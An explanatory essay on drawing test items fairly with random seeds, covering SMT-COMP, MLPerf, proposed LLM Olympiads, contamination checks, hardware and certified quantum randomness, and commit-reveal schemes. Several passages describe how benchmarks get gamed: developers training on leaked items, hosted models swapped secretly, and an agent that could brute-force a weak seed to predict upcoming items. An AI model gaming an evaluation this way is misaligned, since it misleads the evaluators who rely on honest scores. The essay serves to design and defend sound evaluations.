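The 2014 rule was weaker because it added only the whole-number part of the index, which was then around 11,000. About 220 whole numbers lie within 1% of that value, which amounts to less than 8 bits. Multiplying the index by 100 before dropping the decimals takes almost no effort and adds 6.6 bits.

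The 2026 deadline is the end of 10 June "anywhere on Earth", which is 8 a.m. on 11 June in New York, only 90 minutes before the exchange opens. However, the rule uses the first opening "on or after the date specified in the timeline". If that date is 10 June, the index opens about 22 hours before the deadline, and the last entrant can control the seed. The organisers probably mean 11 June, because elsewhere in the rules they reserve the right to start the contest once the exchange has opened on the day after the deadline. Anyone who copies this method should name the exact day and time.

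Other people could try to steer the sum. A trader can push the index up or down, but hitting one particular seed would require controlling the combined price of some 2,000 companies to the nearest hundredth of a point. The firm that calculates the index could change the two decimals without anyone noticing. Choosing the best of 100 values would gain about 2.5 standard deviations, though it is hard to see why such a firm would care about logic solvers. (A randomness beacon avoids this odd dependence on a financial firm, as a later section explains.)

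A dishonest organiser would do better to alter the list of items. The rules let organisers remove formulas they consider inappropriate and trim families of similar ones. If they did this after learning the index, they could try many slightly different lists and keep the one that gave the draw they liked best. The timeline sets no date for finishing the list, but the organisers publish the selection program and the selected formulas, so outsiders can repeat the draw and question any odd omissions.

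### How often the draw decides the winner

The draw is worth this effort because it affects the results. *The 2014 SMT Competition*, by Cok, Déharbe and Weber, describes a 2013 study of earlier contests, in which different random selections changed the order of the winners "in a large fraction of samples".

Suppose a category has 1,000 formulas. Solver A solves 30 that B can't, B solves 20 that A can't, and they do equally well on the rest, so A is better on the full set. If each formula has a 10% chance of selection, A finishes ahead in only 59% of draws, B finishes ahead in 24%, and the rest are ties. If each formula has a 50% chance, A finishes ahead in 90% of draws.

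In 2014 the organisers had enough computing time to run every eligible formula, so they didn't need a draw. They can't do that in 2026. The previous year's contest took almost ten years of processor time, so they have cut the number of formulas. They use every formula in a category of up to 300, 500 from a category of 1,000, and 1,400 from a category of 10,000. Draws this large leave less to luck, so a cheat would gain less by choosing the seed.

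The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a similar contest for problems whose variables can only be 0 or 1, takes a simpler approach, using 2026 as its seed in 2026. PB26's *Benchmarks selection* links to the program and all the lists, so anyone can repeat the draw. An entrant could easily have guessed this seed before submitting, but to predict the draw it would also have needed the final lists and the number of problems to take from each group. An obvious seed limits grinding, since people would question a stranger number. But the organiser set some of the limits per group by hand, and a dishonest organiser could have used those limits to influence the draw.

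### What the draw doesn't protect in SMT-COMP

SMT-COMP hides which items will count but not the items themselves, and the organisers want entrants to practise on them. According to SMT-LIB's *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (2026), entrants used to have only about a month to work on new formulas, so the library now publishes them long before the contest that uses them.

A solver could therefore contain a table with the answer to every formula in the library, and no choice of seed would protect against that. The organisers instead use a program that lightly scrambles each formula and strips out its descriptive notes, which can include the expected answer. Recognising a formula by its surface features counts as cheating under the rules, and the solvers become public, so rivals can examine them.

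Each solver runs on one formula at a time. It may not contact other machines, and before each new run the organisers' software deletes any files the solver has written. Knowing the seed would not help a solver, because it can work only on the formula it has already been given.

### MLPerf releases the seed first

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons to compare how fast different computers run AI models, gives competitors the seed before they submit anything. Submitters run the tests on their own hardware, since no organiser could own every machine. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that 14 organisations submitted more than 600 results in the first round.

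The original MLPerf rules (2019) scheduled the seed's release for a week before the deadline. The example schedule in MLPerf's general rules, as of May 2024, has the same interval, with the chair sending out the seeds on a Friday and submissions due the following Friday. The practice seems to have continued. A copy of the project's instructions at ecosyste.ms tells entrants in the February 2025 round to use the code from the "seed release" or later.

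A program called LoadGen sends queries to the computer. Under the 2019 rules, the seed determines which samples LoadGen takes from a public dataset and in what order. It doesn't select hidden questions. In the scenario that imitates a busy server, queries also arrive at random times. A separate run checks accuracy on every sample exactly once, so a submitter can't learn from the seed which answers will count.

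Giving everyone the same seed stops submitters from trying thousands of seeds and keeping the one with the gentlest bursts of traffic. They can still run the test many times with the official seed and report the luckiest run, though the 2019 MLPerf rules ask them not to.

But a submitter with the seed could also tune its system to one particular sequence of queries. It would know which samples come up twice and when the quiet moments will come. The 2019 rules therefore ban:

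- storing queries or answers, and merging identical queries
- building information about the dataset into the system
- detecting the benchmark and behaving differently for it
- hard-coding the total number of queries
- using knowledge of LoadGen to predict quiet or busy periods.

Submitters have to publish their code, competitors get a week to file objections, and some submitters also face an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) tells auditors to rerun tests of their choice on the submitter's machine and treats a difference of more than 2% as significant. An auditor can check for stored answers by asking the submitter to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system that actually runs the model will then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, they must come from somewhere else. The GPU MODE program that replayed its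 earlier results would have failed this kind of check.

MLPerf could rely less on audits if it made submitters freeze their code before it released the seed, but its schedule includes no such step. The present system works tolerably well for measuring speed because the code is open and rivals are keen to find faults. It would work poorly for testing what a closed language model knows, because the developer could train on the chosen items during that week and no auditor could find the memorised answers by inspecting the weights.

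### A fresh seed for the final

A contest can let people practise on known inputs and still decide the winner on new ones. The investment firm Paradigm did this in a 2026 contest to write the fastest program for part of a language model's calculations on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Each account could submit up to five times an hour, which gave entrants plenty of feedback to overfit to. According to Paradigm's *About the Attention Kernel Challenge*, the organisers reran the top 20 entries three times each on a fresh hidden seed after submissions had closed. The median of the three runs decided the final places.

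Paradigm had published the input distribution, so entrants knew what kinds of input to expect, but a program tuned to the particular inputs of the earlier rounds would lose its advantage. However, the rerun can't help an honest entry that overfitted rivals have pushed down to 21st place. Repeating the same inputs also allows the trick from the GPU MODE contest. A program could save its results during the first run and reuse them in the other two, which would lower its median time.

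*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a similar order of events for language models, based on school olympiads. The organisers would collect tasks, seal them and publish a hash of the encrypted file, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had changed it. Developers would know the rules but not the tasks, or even the types of task. Each developer would submit one frozen model. The organisers would run all the models in the same way, then release the tasks and the marking code.

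The single frozen entry stops developers from choosing their best score after the fact. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It found that providers had privately tested up to 27 versions of a model before publishing one. In the Olympiad, developers could still compare versions privately, but not on the scored tasks.

Nobody has yet run such an Olympiad, and it would depend on secrecy more than SMT-COMP does. SMT-COMP's draw doesn't exist until the solvers are frozen, so nobody can leak it beforehand. The Olympiad's tasks would exist for weeks before the event, and one careless or corrupt committee member could reveal them. Cruz and Aji would limit access to a small committee and bar task authors from competing in that round. The organisers could also seal many more tasks than they need and draw from them after the freeze, so that someone who leaked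 a few wouldn't know whether any would be used.

### Publishing some seeds to catch training on them

If a program generates the test items, an evaluator can detect contamination by publishing a few seeds and keeping others private. The evaluator releases the program, the public seeds and the resulting problems, then tests each new model on both the public and private problems. The same program generated both sets at the same settings, so they should be equally hard apart from chance differences. A clearly higher score on the public set suggests that the model trained on it.

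Cruz and Aji cite a similar result for questions written by people. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8K, and found that the accuracy of some models was up to 13% lower on the new set.

The comparison needs a lot of items. If a model gets 60% right, the difference between its scores on two sets of 500 items has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so a gap of six or seven points would be good evidence. With 16 items in each set, the standard error is 17 points, and the comparison would detect only blatant memorisation.

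The private seeds also have to be hard to guess. An evaluator that publishes seeds 10 to 13 shouldn't use 14 to 17 as the private ones, because a developer could guess them and generate the same problems. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer sees the private problems during the test, so the evaluator needs new private seeds for the next model, which take almost no effort to generate.

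This method can't detect a developer that uses the public program to generate a million practice problems with other seeds, because its model will improve equally on both sets. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test is for, since the model may really have learned to solve problems of that type.

### When freezing first doesn't work

An SMT solver can't go online during the contest, but many AI agents can. The entrants' numbers, the stock index and the selection program that determine SMT-COMP's seed are all public once the stock exchange has opened. In a test with a similar public seed, an agent with web access could work out which items were coming and look for their answers. If the program generated the items from the seed, the agent could reproduce the whole test, including any answers the program calculates.

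Cutting off an agent's web access may not be enough if the seed is weak. An offline agent that knows everything except the index's opening value can try all 44,000 likely values and keep the one that matches the items it has seen so far. At 10 microseconds per draw, this takes less than half a second. An evaluator whose agents can run code should therefore use a long secret seed, even if it draws the seed after the freeze, and publish the seed only after the test.

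Hosted models are a problem because the evaluator can't tell whether they are frozen. The developer may promise to keep the same version running, but it can still change the model, add a hidden tool or send certain questions to another system. Cruz and Aji concede that version commitments and short test windows are "procedural safeguards, not technical guarantees". They would report hosted models separately from those the organisers run themselves. They also suggest asking the same question twice to see whether the answer changes, which may reveal an accidental update but won't catch a developer that has secretly added the right answers.

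For hosted models, a public seed is safe only once the test is over. SMT-COMP publishes its selection when the contest begins, and the contest runs for several weeks. A developer of a hosted model could use that time to train on the selected items. If the evaluator keeps the seed secret, the developer still sees each item as it arrives but can't prepare for later ones.

Freezing also protects a test only against the models frozen for it. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that later models may be trained on the Olympiad's tasks once the organisers release them. A 2027 model could then do better on the 2026 tasks than a 2026 model simply because it was trained on them. A fair comparison requires testing both models on new items. This is easy if the older model has open weights, but if it was available only on its developer's servers, the developer may have withdrawn it.

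## What do physical and certified randomness add?

A cryptographic generator can turn a secret seed of 256 unpredictable bits into billions of bits, but no algorithm can supply the seed itself, which has to come from the physical world. An evaluator could flip a coin 256 times or roll a die 100 times, since each roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Most evaluators will take the bits from a chip instead.

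### From electronic noise to a seed

A hardware generator measures something too small and erratic to predict. In one common design, a circuit has two stable states, 0 and 1. A clock keeps pushing it to the balance point between them, and the random motion of electrons tips it into one state or the other. Another design reads a fast oscillator at moments set by a slower one, whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably.

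No real circuit is perfectly balanced, so the raw bits favour ones or zeros, and neighbouring bits may be related. The designer therefore has to estimate their min-entropy. NIST's standard for such sources starts with a million raw samples. If 530,000 of them are ones, the simplest estimate adds 0.13 percentage points to the 53% as a margin for sampling error, which gives −log₂ 0.5313 ≈ 0.91 bits of min-entropy per raw bit. At that rate, 281 raw bits contain the 256 bits of min-entropy that a seed needs.

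This estimate considers only how often each value occurs. A faulty circuit that produced alternating 0s and 1s would score nearly one bit per sample, although its output is predictable. The NIST standard therefore takes the lowest of ten estimates, several of which are based on predicting each sample from earlier ones. If the designer's analysis of the circuit gives a lower figure, the standard uses that instead.

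An extractor then turns the uneven bits into a shorter string of nearly uniform bits. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a simple one in 1951. It takes the raw bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If ones come up 60% of the time, 01 and 10 each have a probability of 24%, so 0 and 1 are equally likely in the output. But 100 raw bits yield only 24 output bits on average, and the method fails if the bits influence each other.

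No fixed rule for extracting random bits works for every source. Any rule that turns 1,000 raw bits into one output bit must give the same output, say 0, for at least half of all possible inputs. A source that picked evenly among those inputs would have at least 999 bits of min-entropy, yet the output would always be 0.

A seeded extractor avoids this problem by choosing the rule at random, independently of the source. In the Toeplitz extractor, the seed is a string of bits, and each output bit uses a different stretch of it. Suppose the raw bits are 1010 and the seed is 10110. The last four bits of the seed, 0110, have a 1 in the second and third places, so the first output bit is the XOR of the second and third raw bits, 0 and 1, which is 1. The four seed bits starting one place to the left are 1011, so the second output bit is the XOR of the first, third and fourth raw bits, 1, 1 and 0,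 which is 0. For the output to be within a distance *ε* of uniform, it has to be about 2 log₂(1/*ε*) bits shorter than the min-entropy of the source, or about 40 bits shorter if *ε* is one in a million.

An evaluator who needs one seed can hash plenty of raw data with SHA-256. SHA-256 is also a fixed rule, but there is no reason to expect circuit noise to be correlated with its inner workings.

### Why operating systems mix sources

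Many processors include a hardware random number generator, which programs can use through the RDSEED instruction. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) reports criticism that such generators are hard to audit and can fail without anyone noticing. Linux therefore also draws on other sources, such as the pattern of memory use and the user's keystrokes.

Mixing works because a good source can make up for a bad one. If one source gives ones 60% of the time and an independent source gives them 70% of the time, their XOR gives ones 46% of the time, which is closer to even than either source. If one source fails and produces only zeros, the XOR equals the other source's output.

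The sources must be independent, since the XOR of a source with a copy of itself is all zeros. Someone who controls one source and sees the other outputs before fixing their own can also choose the result, as the last SMT-COMP entrant could without the stock index. An evaluator who combines a suspect chip with dice should therefore record the chip's number before rolling the dice.

### The 1969 draft lottery

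People watching a physical draw can't see whether it is uniform. On 1 December 1969, US officials drew birth dates to decide the order in which young men would be conscripted during the Vietnam War. They had put the 366 dates into capsules, loaded the capsules into a box one month at a time starting with January, and poured them into a large jar. They had not mixed the capsules enough, and dates from late in the year tended to come out early.

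In a fair lottery, a month's dates would average about position 183.5. December's average was 121.5, and 26 of its 31 dates came up in the first half. A fair lottery would give December an average that low only about once in 3,000 attempts. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, so the poor mixing made men born in December more likely to be called. For the next lottery, statisticians at the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, prepared random orders in advance, and officials drew dates from one drum and numbers from another.

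An evaluator who adds slips of paper to a box topic by topic could make the same mistake. In the earlier 10,000-item example, suppose poor mixing gives the 500 newest items a 10% chance of selection instead of 5%. A developer that guesses this and prepares for those 500 will find 50 of them on the test instead of 25, and its model will score 64% instead of 62%. The gain is small because the draw is still hard to predict even though it isn't uniform, just as nobody in 1969 could have known that the first date would be 14 September.

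### The memory stick problem

A supplier could flip a fair coin billions of times, store the results, keep a copy, and sell a "random number generator" that plays them back. Amer and colleagues call this a memory stick attack. The bits come from fair coin flips, so they will pass any statistical test as well as fresh ones would. The supplier knows every bit in advance, even though the buyer can't predict them. One terabyte of storage could hold 31 billion 256-bit seeds.

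The supplier can even do without the storage by building in a secret key and running a cryptographic generator such as ChaCha20. Nobody could tell the output from noise without breaking the cipher, so testing can reveal a faulty device but can't detect this kind of fraud.

Dual_EC_DRBG, the withdrawn NIST generator, shows how a supplier could do something similar even with a published algorithm. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Points on such a curve can be added, and *sP* means the sum of *s* copies of *P*. The generator uses its secret state *s* to calculate *sQ*, outputs most of the digits of one coordinate, and then calculates *sP* to get its next state. This looks safe because working out *s* from *sQ* is infeasible.

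But whoever chose the two points could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. They could then multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, which reveals the generator's next state and all later output. The usual version outputs 240 of the coordinate's 256 bits, leaving only 65,536 possibilities for the rest. Cryptographers had noticed the possible backdoor by 2007, the year Amer and colleagues give for the standard, but the generator remained one of NIST's four approved generators until 2014. Amer and colleagues say that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks confirmed that the NSA had installed the backdoor deliberately.

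Suppose an evaluator follows good practice by taking a new 256-bit seed from this generator for each test and publishing it afterwards so that outsiders can check the draw. Each published seed contains one full output and 16 bits of the next, which is usually enough to narrow the generator's possible states to one or two. Anyone who knew *d* could then calculate the seed for the next test. Mixing each seed with a few dozen rolls of a die would have prevented this.

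### Bits that nobody could have stored

Certification aims to rule out a device that only replays numbers stored in advance. The buyer sets the device a task that it can't perform using stored answers, so a device that succeeds must be producing new random results.

In a Bell test, two separated stations play a game. In each round, each station receives a random question, 0 or 1, and replies with 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, in which case their answers must differ.

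Suppose both stations use stored answers. To win every time, the left station's answer to question 0 must match both of the right station's answers, so the right station must answer both questions the same way. But the left station's answer to question 1 must match one of those two answers and differ from the other, which is impossible if they are the same. Stations with stored answers can therefore win on at most three of the four question pairs, or 75% of the time. Stations that measure entangled particles can win up to about 85% of the time.

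A rate reliably above 75% shows that the answers weren't fixed beforehand, as long as neither station could learn the other's question in time. A higher rate guarantees more randomness. At 80%, even an opponent who knows everything about the devices can guess a station's answer at most 87% of the time, which gives 0.19 bits of min-entropy per round.

CURBy, the public service run by NIST and the University of Colorado, uses a version of this test. A laser creates entangled pairs of photons, and optical fibres carry them to two stations 110 metres apart (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024, *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*). Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to cover that distance, and each station records its result before any signal about the other's question could arrive.

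Each run has 15 million trials and takes about a minute. A single trial yields very little randomness because most laser pulses produce no photon pair. On average the experiment took 10.8 seconds to reach the required 820 bits of min-entropy, or roughly 0.0003 bits per trial. An extractor then turned the results of the whole run into 512 nearly uniform bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs (99.7%) succeeded. Most failures came from software errors in the timing equipment.

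Kavuri and colleagues list what a user must still assume: that no signal can travel faster than light, which few people would dispute; that the questions are independent of the devices; that time and distance are measured accurately; and that the recording equipment is trustworthy and secure. NIST, the university and a separate beacon called drand, which supplies the extractor's seed, keep linked records so that none of them can secretly change its data later. But these records can't show that the data came from photons. Aaronson and Hung (2023), in *Certified Randomness from Quantum Supremacy*, point out that someone who downloads the bits has no obvious way to check that the two stations couldn't communicate.

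### A quantum computer with a deadline

Aaronson and Hung's own protocol needs only one device, and the buyer can use it over the internet:

1. The buyer generates a random circuit, a sequence of operations on *n* qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits), and sends it to a quantum computer.
2. The operator runs the circuit, measures the qubits and returns the resulting string of *n* bits before a deadline.
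3. After many rounds, the buyer selects some of them at random and calculates on ordinary computers how likely each returned string was.
4. If the strings score well enough, the buyer puts all of them through a seeded extractor.

The score is the average of 2ⁿ × *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the circuit would produce the returned string. Suppose a circuit on two qubits produces its four possible strings with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. An honest operator will average 0.46, and one that ignores the circuit and guesses evenly will average 0. (For large random circuits, a perfect quantum computer averages about 1.)

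In this example, an operator that always returned the most likely string would score 1, higher than an honest operator, without producing any randomness. The deadline is meant to prevent this. The operator would have to simulate the circuit to find a likely string without running it, and each extra qubit roughly doubles the work. A quantum computer can produce likely strings quickly, but the operator can't choose which one it produces.

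The security proof depends on Aaronson and Hung's Long List Hardness Assumption, which concerns a list of circuits, each paired with a string. The list is exponentially long in the number of qubits. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently verify whether the strings came from the circuits or from coin flips, even with a quantum computer and help from an all-powerful but untrusted adviser. Aaronson and Hung call the assumption nonstandard but plausible, and prove it for an idealised kind of circuit.

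### What the 2025 experiments certified

Two experiments in 2025 used quantum computers from the company Quantinuum that store qubits in trapped ions. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. Most of the researchers from outside Quantinuum came from the bank JPMorganChase, which has applied for a patent related to the first experiment.

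| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits used | 56 | 64 |
| Rounds counted | 30,010 | 23,651 |
| Average time to answer | 2.15 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Answers checked | 1,522 | 11,961 |
| Score | 0.32 | 0.59 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assumed a cheat with a perfect quantum computer and four times the power of Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. This cheat could simulate most of the circuits on the supercomputer, but would have to run at least 1,297 of them on the quantum computer to pass. Each of these contributes 55 bits of min-entropy, for a total of 71,313 bits after a small deduction for statistical error. The extractor turned them into 71,273 nearly uniform bits.

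Checking a circuit meant simulating it exactly, which took 100 seconds on the entire Frontier supercomputer, so all 1,522 checks would have taken about 42 hours there. The researchers spread the work over four supercomputers. Aaronson, in *On the JPMC/Quantinuum certified quantum randomness demo*, calls this a major problem because checking takes about as much computation as cheating. He expects that most people won't use the method in the near future and will generate random bits in simpler ways.

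The guarantee is also weaker than it looks from the number of bits. The machine wasn't good enough for Aaronson and Hung's proof to apply, so the result holds only against cheats that either run each circuit honestly or simulate it by the best known method. Against a cheat with the computing power of six Frontier supercomputers instead of four, the certified amount drops almost to zero at the same level of security. Frontier has about 38,000 graphics processors, while the largest AI data centres have several hundred thousand newer ones. The leading AI developers are among the few organisations that could afford to cheat on this scale. An evaluator would have to worry about this if a developer owned the quantum computer or was working with its owner.

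The second experiment made cheating much harder. The buyer sent each circuit one layer at a time and held back the final measurement instructions until the qubits were ready. A cheat then had only 30 milliseconds to finish a simulation. Light can travel 4,500 kilometres and back in that time, so anyone further away couldn't have answered before the deadline.

The researchers also allowed for the possibility that the buyer's own random numbers may be poor. By combining the quantum computer's output with numbers from RDSEED, they could extract nearly uniform bits even if RDSEED had only 0.41 bits of min-entropy per bit. This result assumes that a cheater has at most five times the computing power of Aurora, the supercomputer that did the checking, and it allows an error of one in a thousand.

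### Certification after the Aaronson-Ambainis proof

A protocol by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry needs neither the deadline nor the supercomputer. The device has to find a string that belongs to a particular error-correcting code and whose symbols all hash to 0 under a public hash function. If the code's strings have 100 symbols and half of all symbols hash to 0 in each position, a random string from the code will work about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Anyone can check a solution quickly.

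Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that an ordinary computer would need exponentially many hash calculations to find a solution, whereas a quantum computer would need few. Their quantum method returns a random solution each time. To certify randomness, they also had to show that no efficient quantum method could return the same solution every time, which they did by assuming the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

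The conjecture is about polynomials that take *n* bits and always give a value between 0 and 1. If the polynomial has a low degree *d* (the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term) and its value varies noticeably from input to input, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. In November 2026, Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved this. Some bit always has an influence of at least

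(Var / *d*)⁷

where Var is the variance of the polynomial's value over all inputs, and influence means the average squared change in value when that bit flips. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof within a research system that Turturean had built at the company Physical Superintelligence, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain the argument in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, and Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) give a shorter one in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*.

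Such a polynomial gives the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs yes, with the hash function's values as its input. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability for most hash functions with few lookups, by repeatedly looking up the most influential value and substituting it until the polynomial hardly varies. If a quantum device always gave the same solution to a given puzzle, each bit of that solution would be the answer to a yes-or-no question, so an ordinary computer could work out the bits one by one. Yamakawa and Zhandry had already proved that an ordinary computer can't solve the puzzle, so the device's solutions must vary.

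"Without many lookups" is generous. For a quantum algorithm that makes *T* lookups, Turturean shows that an ordinary computer needs at most

(4*T*)⁸ / (*ε*¹⁴ *δ*⁸)

to come within *ε* of the right probability on all but a fraction *δ* of inputs. With ten quantum lookups and both errors at 10%, that is about 7 × 10³⁴. The number grows far more slowly than the difficulty of the puzzle, so the argument works, but only for large puzzles.

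Other researchers had already found ways to avoid the conjecture. *Certified Randomness without Structure Against Shallow-Query Adversaries* (Khurana, Roberts and Tal, 2026) proved the original protocol secure against devices that can make only a few rounds of lookups. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (Coladangelo, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by using a different code and making each symbol more likely to hash to 0. With the November proof, the original protocol no longer depends on an unproved conjecture either.

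All these proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random table that everyone can consult. A real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short formula, and no proof rules out a shortcut through it. No one can run the protocol yet, either. Amer and colleagues say the decoding step is beyond today's quantum computers.

The main protocols compare as follows. The third, by Zvika Brakerski and others, uses the same kind of lattice problem as post-quantum cryptography.

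| Protocol | Main assumption | Cost of checking | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell test | The stations can't communicate during a trial | Low, but only on site | Yes, in CURBy |
| Aaronson and Hung | Nobody can fake the score before the deadline | Needs supercomputers | Experiments only |
| Brakerski and others | A lattice problem is hard even for quantum computers | Low, but needs a secret key | No |
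| Yamakawa and Zhandry | The hash function acts like a random table | Low, for anyone | No |

### What a draw would gain

The first trapped-ion experiment certified enough bits for 278 seeds, and an evaluator needs one seed per test. As the 10,000-item example showed, a certified seed is no better than an ordinary unpredictable one, so certification helps only if somebody might secretly know the ordinary seed.

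An evaluator must already have trusted random bits to get certified ones. Each CURBy run uses 30 million random bits from ordinary hardware generators to choose the questions for the two stations. In the first trapped-ion experiment, the researchers counted only 32 bits of random input, the seed for the circuits. They left out the extractor's seed because it can be reused, but a Toeplitz extractor of that size needs a seed of about 1.75 million bits. An evaluator who has that many trusted bits could use the first 256 for the draw without generating certified bits.

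Certified bits also aren't necessarily secret. A test can show that nobody knew the bits before the device produced them, but the device's operator can read them as they appear. If the operator passes them to a developer before the freeze, the developer can calculate the draw. The operator and developer could even be the same company, since Google builds both quantum computers and language models. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) describes another way to certify random bits publicly and acknowledges that the bits are intentionally not private. The evaluator can fix this by mixing in its own secret seed, but that seed would have been enough by itself.

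Certification doesn't completely prevent grinding either. In *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate*, Jain, Mutreja and Roberts (2026) improve the hash-puzzle method so that the output is almost uniform and the person checking it needs no random bits. They also explain that the output can't be perfectly uniform, because the operator can generate many valid outputs and publish only the one it prefers. Choosing the best of 1,000 reduces min-entropy by about ten bits, so a 256-bit output would still have about 246, which is plenty for cryptography. But an operator that favoured one model could use those 1,000 attempts to find a draw that put that model's lead about three standard deviations above average. To prevent this, somebody else has to add randomness after the operator has committed to an output.

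### Distrust, and the cheaper remedy

Certified randomness is most useful to an evaluator that can't trust its hardware. An evaluator that tests a model on a machine rented from the model's developer, as AVERI did in Google's double-blind pilot, would get any random numbers from equipment the developer controls. A certified source could show that its numbers were fresh, which no statistical test can do.

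Dice could solve that problem too. If a loaded die shows a six 20% of the time and no other face more often, each roll has about 2.32 bits of min-entropy. Ten such dice thrown 15 times give about 348 bits. The evaluator can record some output from the suspect chip, append the dice rolls, and hash everything with SHA-256. Predicting the seed would then require knowing the dice rolls as well as the chip's output. Dice and certified randomness both require an uncompromised computer, either to do the hashing or to check the certificate.

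Parties that distrust one another, such as two rival developers and an evaluator, could use certified randomness, but a simpler method may be enough. For certified randomness, Amer and colleagues propose that the parties jointly generate the challenges for the quantum computer, so that none of them can collude with its operator. A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested the simpler method, in which each party picks a random number and publishes its hash. After all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers and XORs them. As with the SMT-COMP entrants' numbers, one honest random choice makes the result unpredictable. A party could still refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so the rules need a penalty for refusing.

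Aaronson and one of the experimenters replied that the quantum protocol produces far more random bits than the parties put in. That matters for a service that uses a constant stream of random bits, but an evaluator can expand 256 bits with a cryptographic generator. Aaronson and Hung also argue that the XOR is unpredictable only in practice, whereas the quantum output is fundamentally unpredictable and remains so even if somebody later breaks the generator that produced the challenges. Amer and colleagues call this everlasting security.

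Lasting security has some value for an evaluator that publishes its old seeds. If all the seeds came from one generator and somebody broke it years later, they could work out unpublished seeds and use them to identify the items still held in reserve. Rolling dice for every seed would prevent this equally well, because there would be no generator to break.

Certification has one advantage over dice and XORed numbers, which is that a proof of the kind Jain and colleagues describe would let a stranger check the bits without trusting any of the participants. A dice roll is convincing only to the people in the room, and an XOR only to those who contributed a number or trust somebody who did. The proof alone doesn't show when the bits were generated, so an operator could generate them early and leak them. Jain and colleagues address this by tying each output to a label, which can include the previous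 outputs and other public data. If the label contains something that nobody knew before the freeze, the bits must have been generated after it.

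## How can outsiders check a draw while the items stay secret?

An evaluator that draws its items in private could redraw until it liked the result, or replace a few items afterwards, without outsiders knowing. Publishing the whole bank would let everyone check the draw but would also ruin the test. The usual solution is to commit publicly to the bank's contents without revealing them, then use a value that nobody controls to select the items.

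### Fix the bank, then wait

The evaluator first hashes every item with SHA-256 and publishes the list of hashes. Changing even one comma in an item changes its hash, and nobody knows how to find a second text with the same hash, so the evaluator can't alter the bank afterwards without being caught.

If the evaluator publishes plain hashes, a developer who suspects that the bank contains a certain question can hash that question and look for the result in the list. The evaluator therefore adds a secret salt, a long random string, to each item before hashing it. To reveal an item later, the evaluator publishes its text and salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the list. The other items stay hidden because each has its own salt.

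The evaluator also announces which future public value it will use. When that value appears, the evaluator hashes it together with the hash of the whole list to get the seed. Because the seed depends on the list, two banks of the same size don't get the same positions from the same public value. The evaluator must fix the list before the value appears, so that it can't reorder the bank to suit the value.

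### Committees, ballots and the NIST beacon

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has long used this order of events to choose people. Each year it picks ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, describes the method. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the selection program and the names of some future public events, such as lottery draws. After the events, anyone can run the program on their results to check the selection.

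Eastlake's worked example has 25 volunteers and three invented sources of randomness (two lotteries and a day of horse races). The program joins the winning numbers into one string and hashes it with a counter. Dividing the first hash by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, so volunteer 17 gets the first place. The program then divides the next hash by 24, and so on.

Much of Eastlake's advice applies to test items, and some of it comes from past failures. The last source to appear should supply much of the randomness, since someone with a little influence over it could otherwise work out every possible result and steer towards the best one. Trading suspensions, mergers and changes in rounding have caused problems with stock prices, so Eastlake prefers lotteries. SMT-COMP takes that risk by using a stock index for its seed. The organiser should never remove a name from the published list, because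 doing so would change the divisor and possibly every later choice. If a volunteer turns out to be ineligible, the program skips that person and picks one more. An evaluator that finds a broken item after the draw should likewise skip it and take the next one, under a rule announced beforehand.

Election officials use a similar method to check vote counts. They fix a list of the ballots, generate a seed in public, and compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. The seed often comes from dice. Colorado's election rules, for example, call for at least 20 rolls of a ten-sided die at a public meeting, which gives about 66 bits of randomness.

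A beacon can also convince people who weren't at the meeting. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest suggested to NIST that a public source of randomness could help with auditing voting machines, and this helped to start its beacon project. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, explain how to use such a beacon to choose polling places for an audit. Before the value appears, the auditor should fix:

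- the beacon and the exact time of the value
- the list of polling places and how many to choose
- the program that turns the seed into a selection
- what happens if the beacon fails at that moment.

The auditor puts all this in a statement and publishes the statement's hash. Joining that hash to the beacon value and hashing the result gives the seed.

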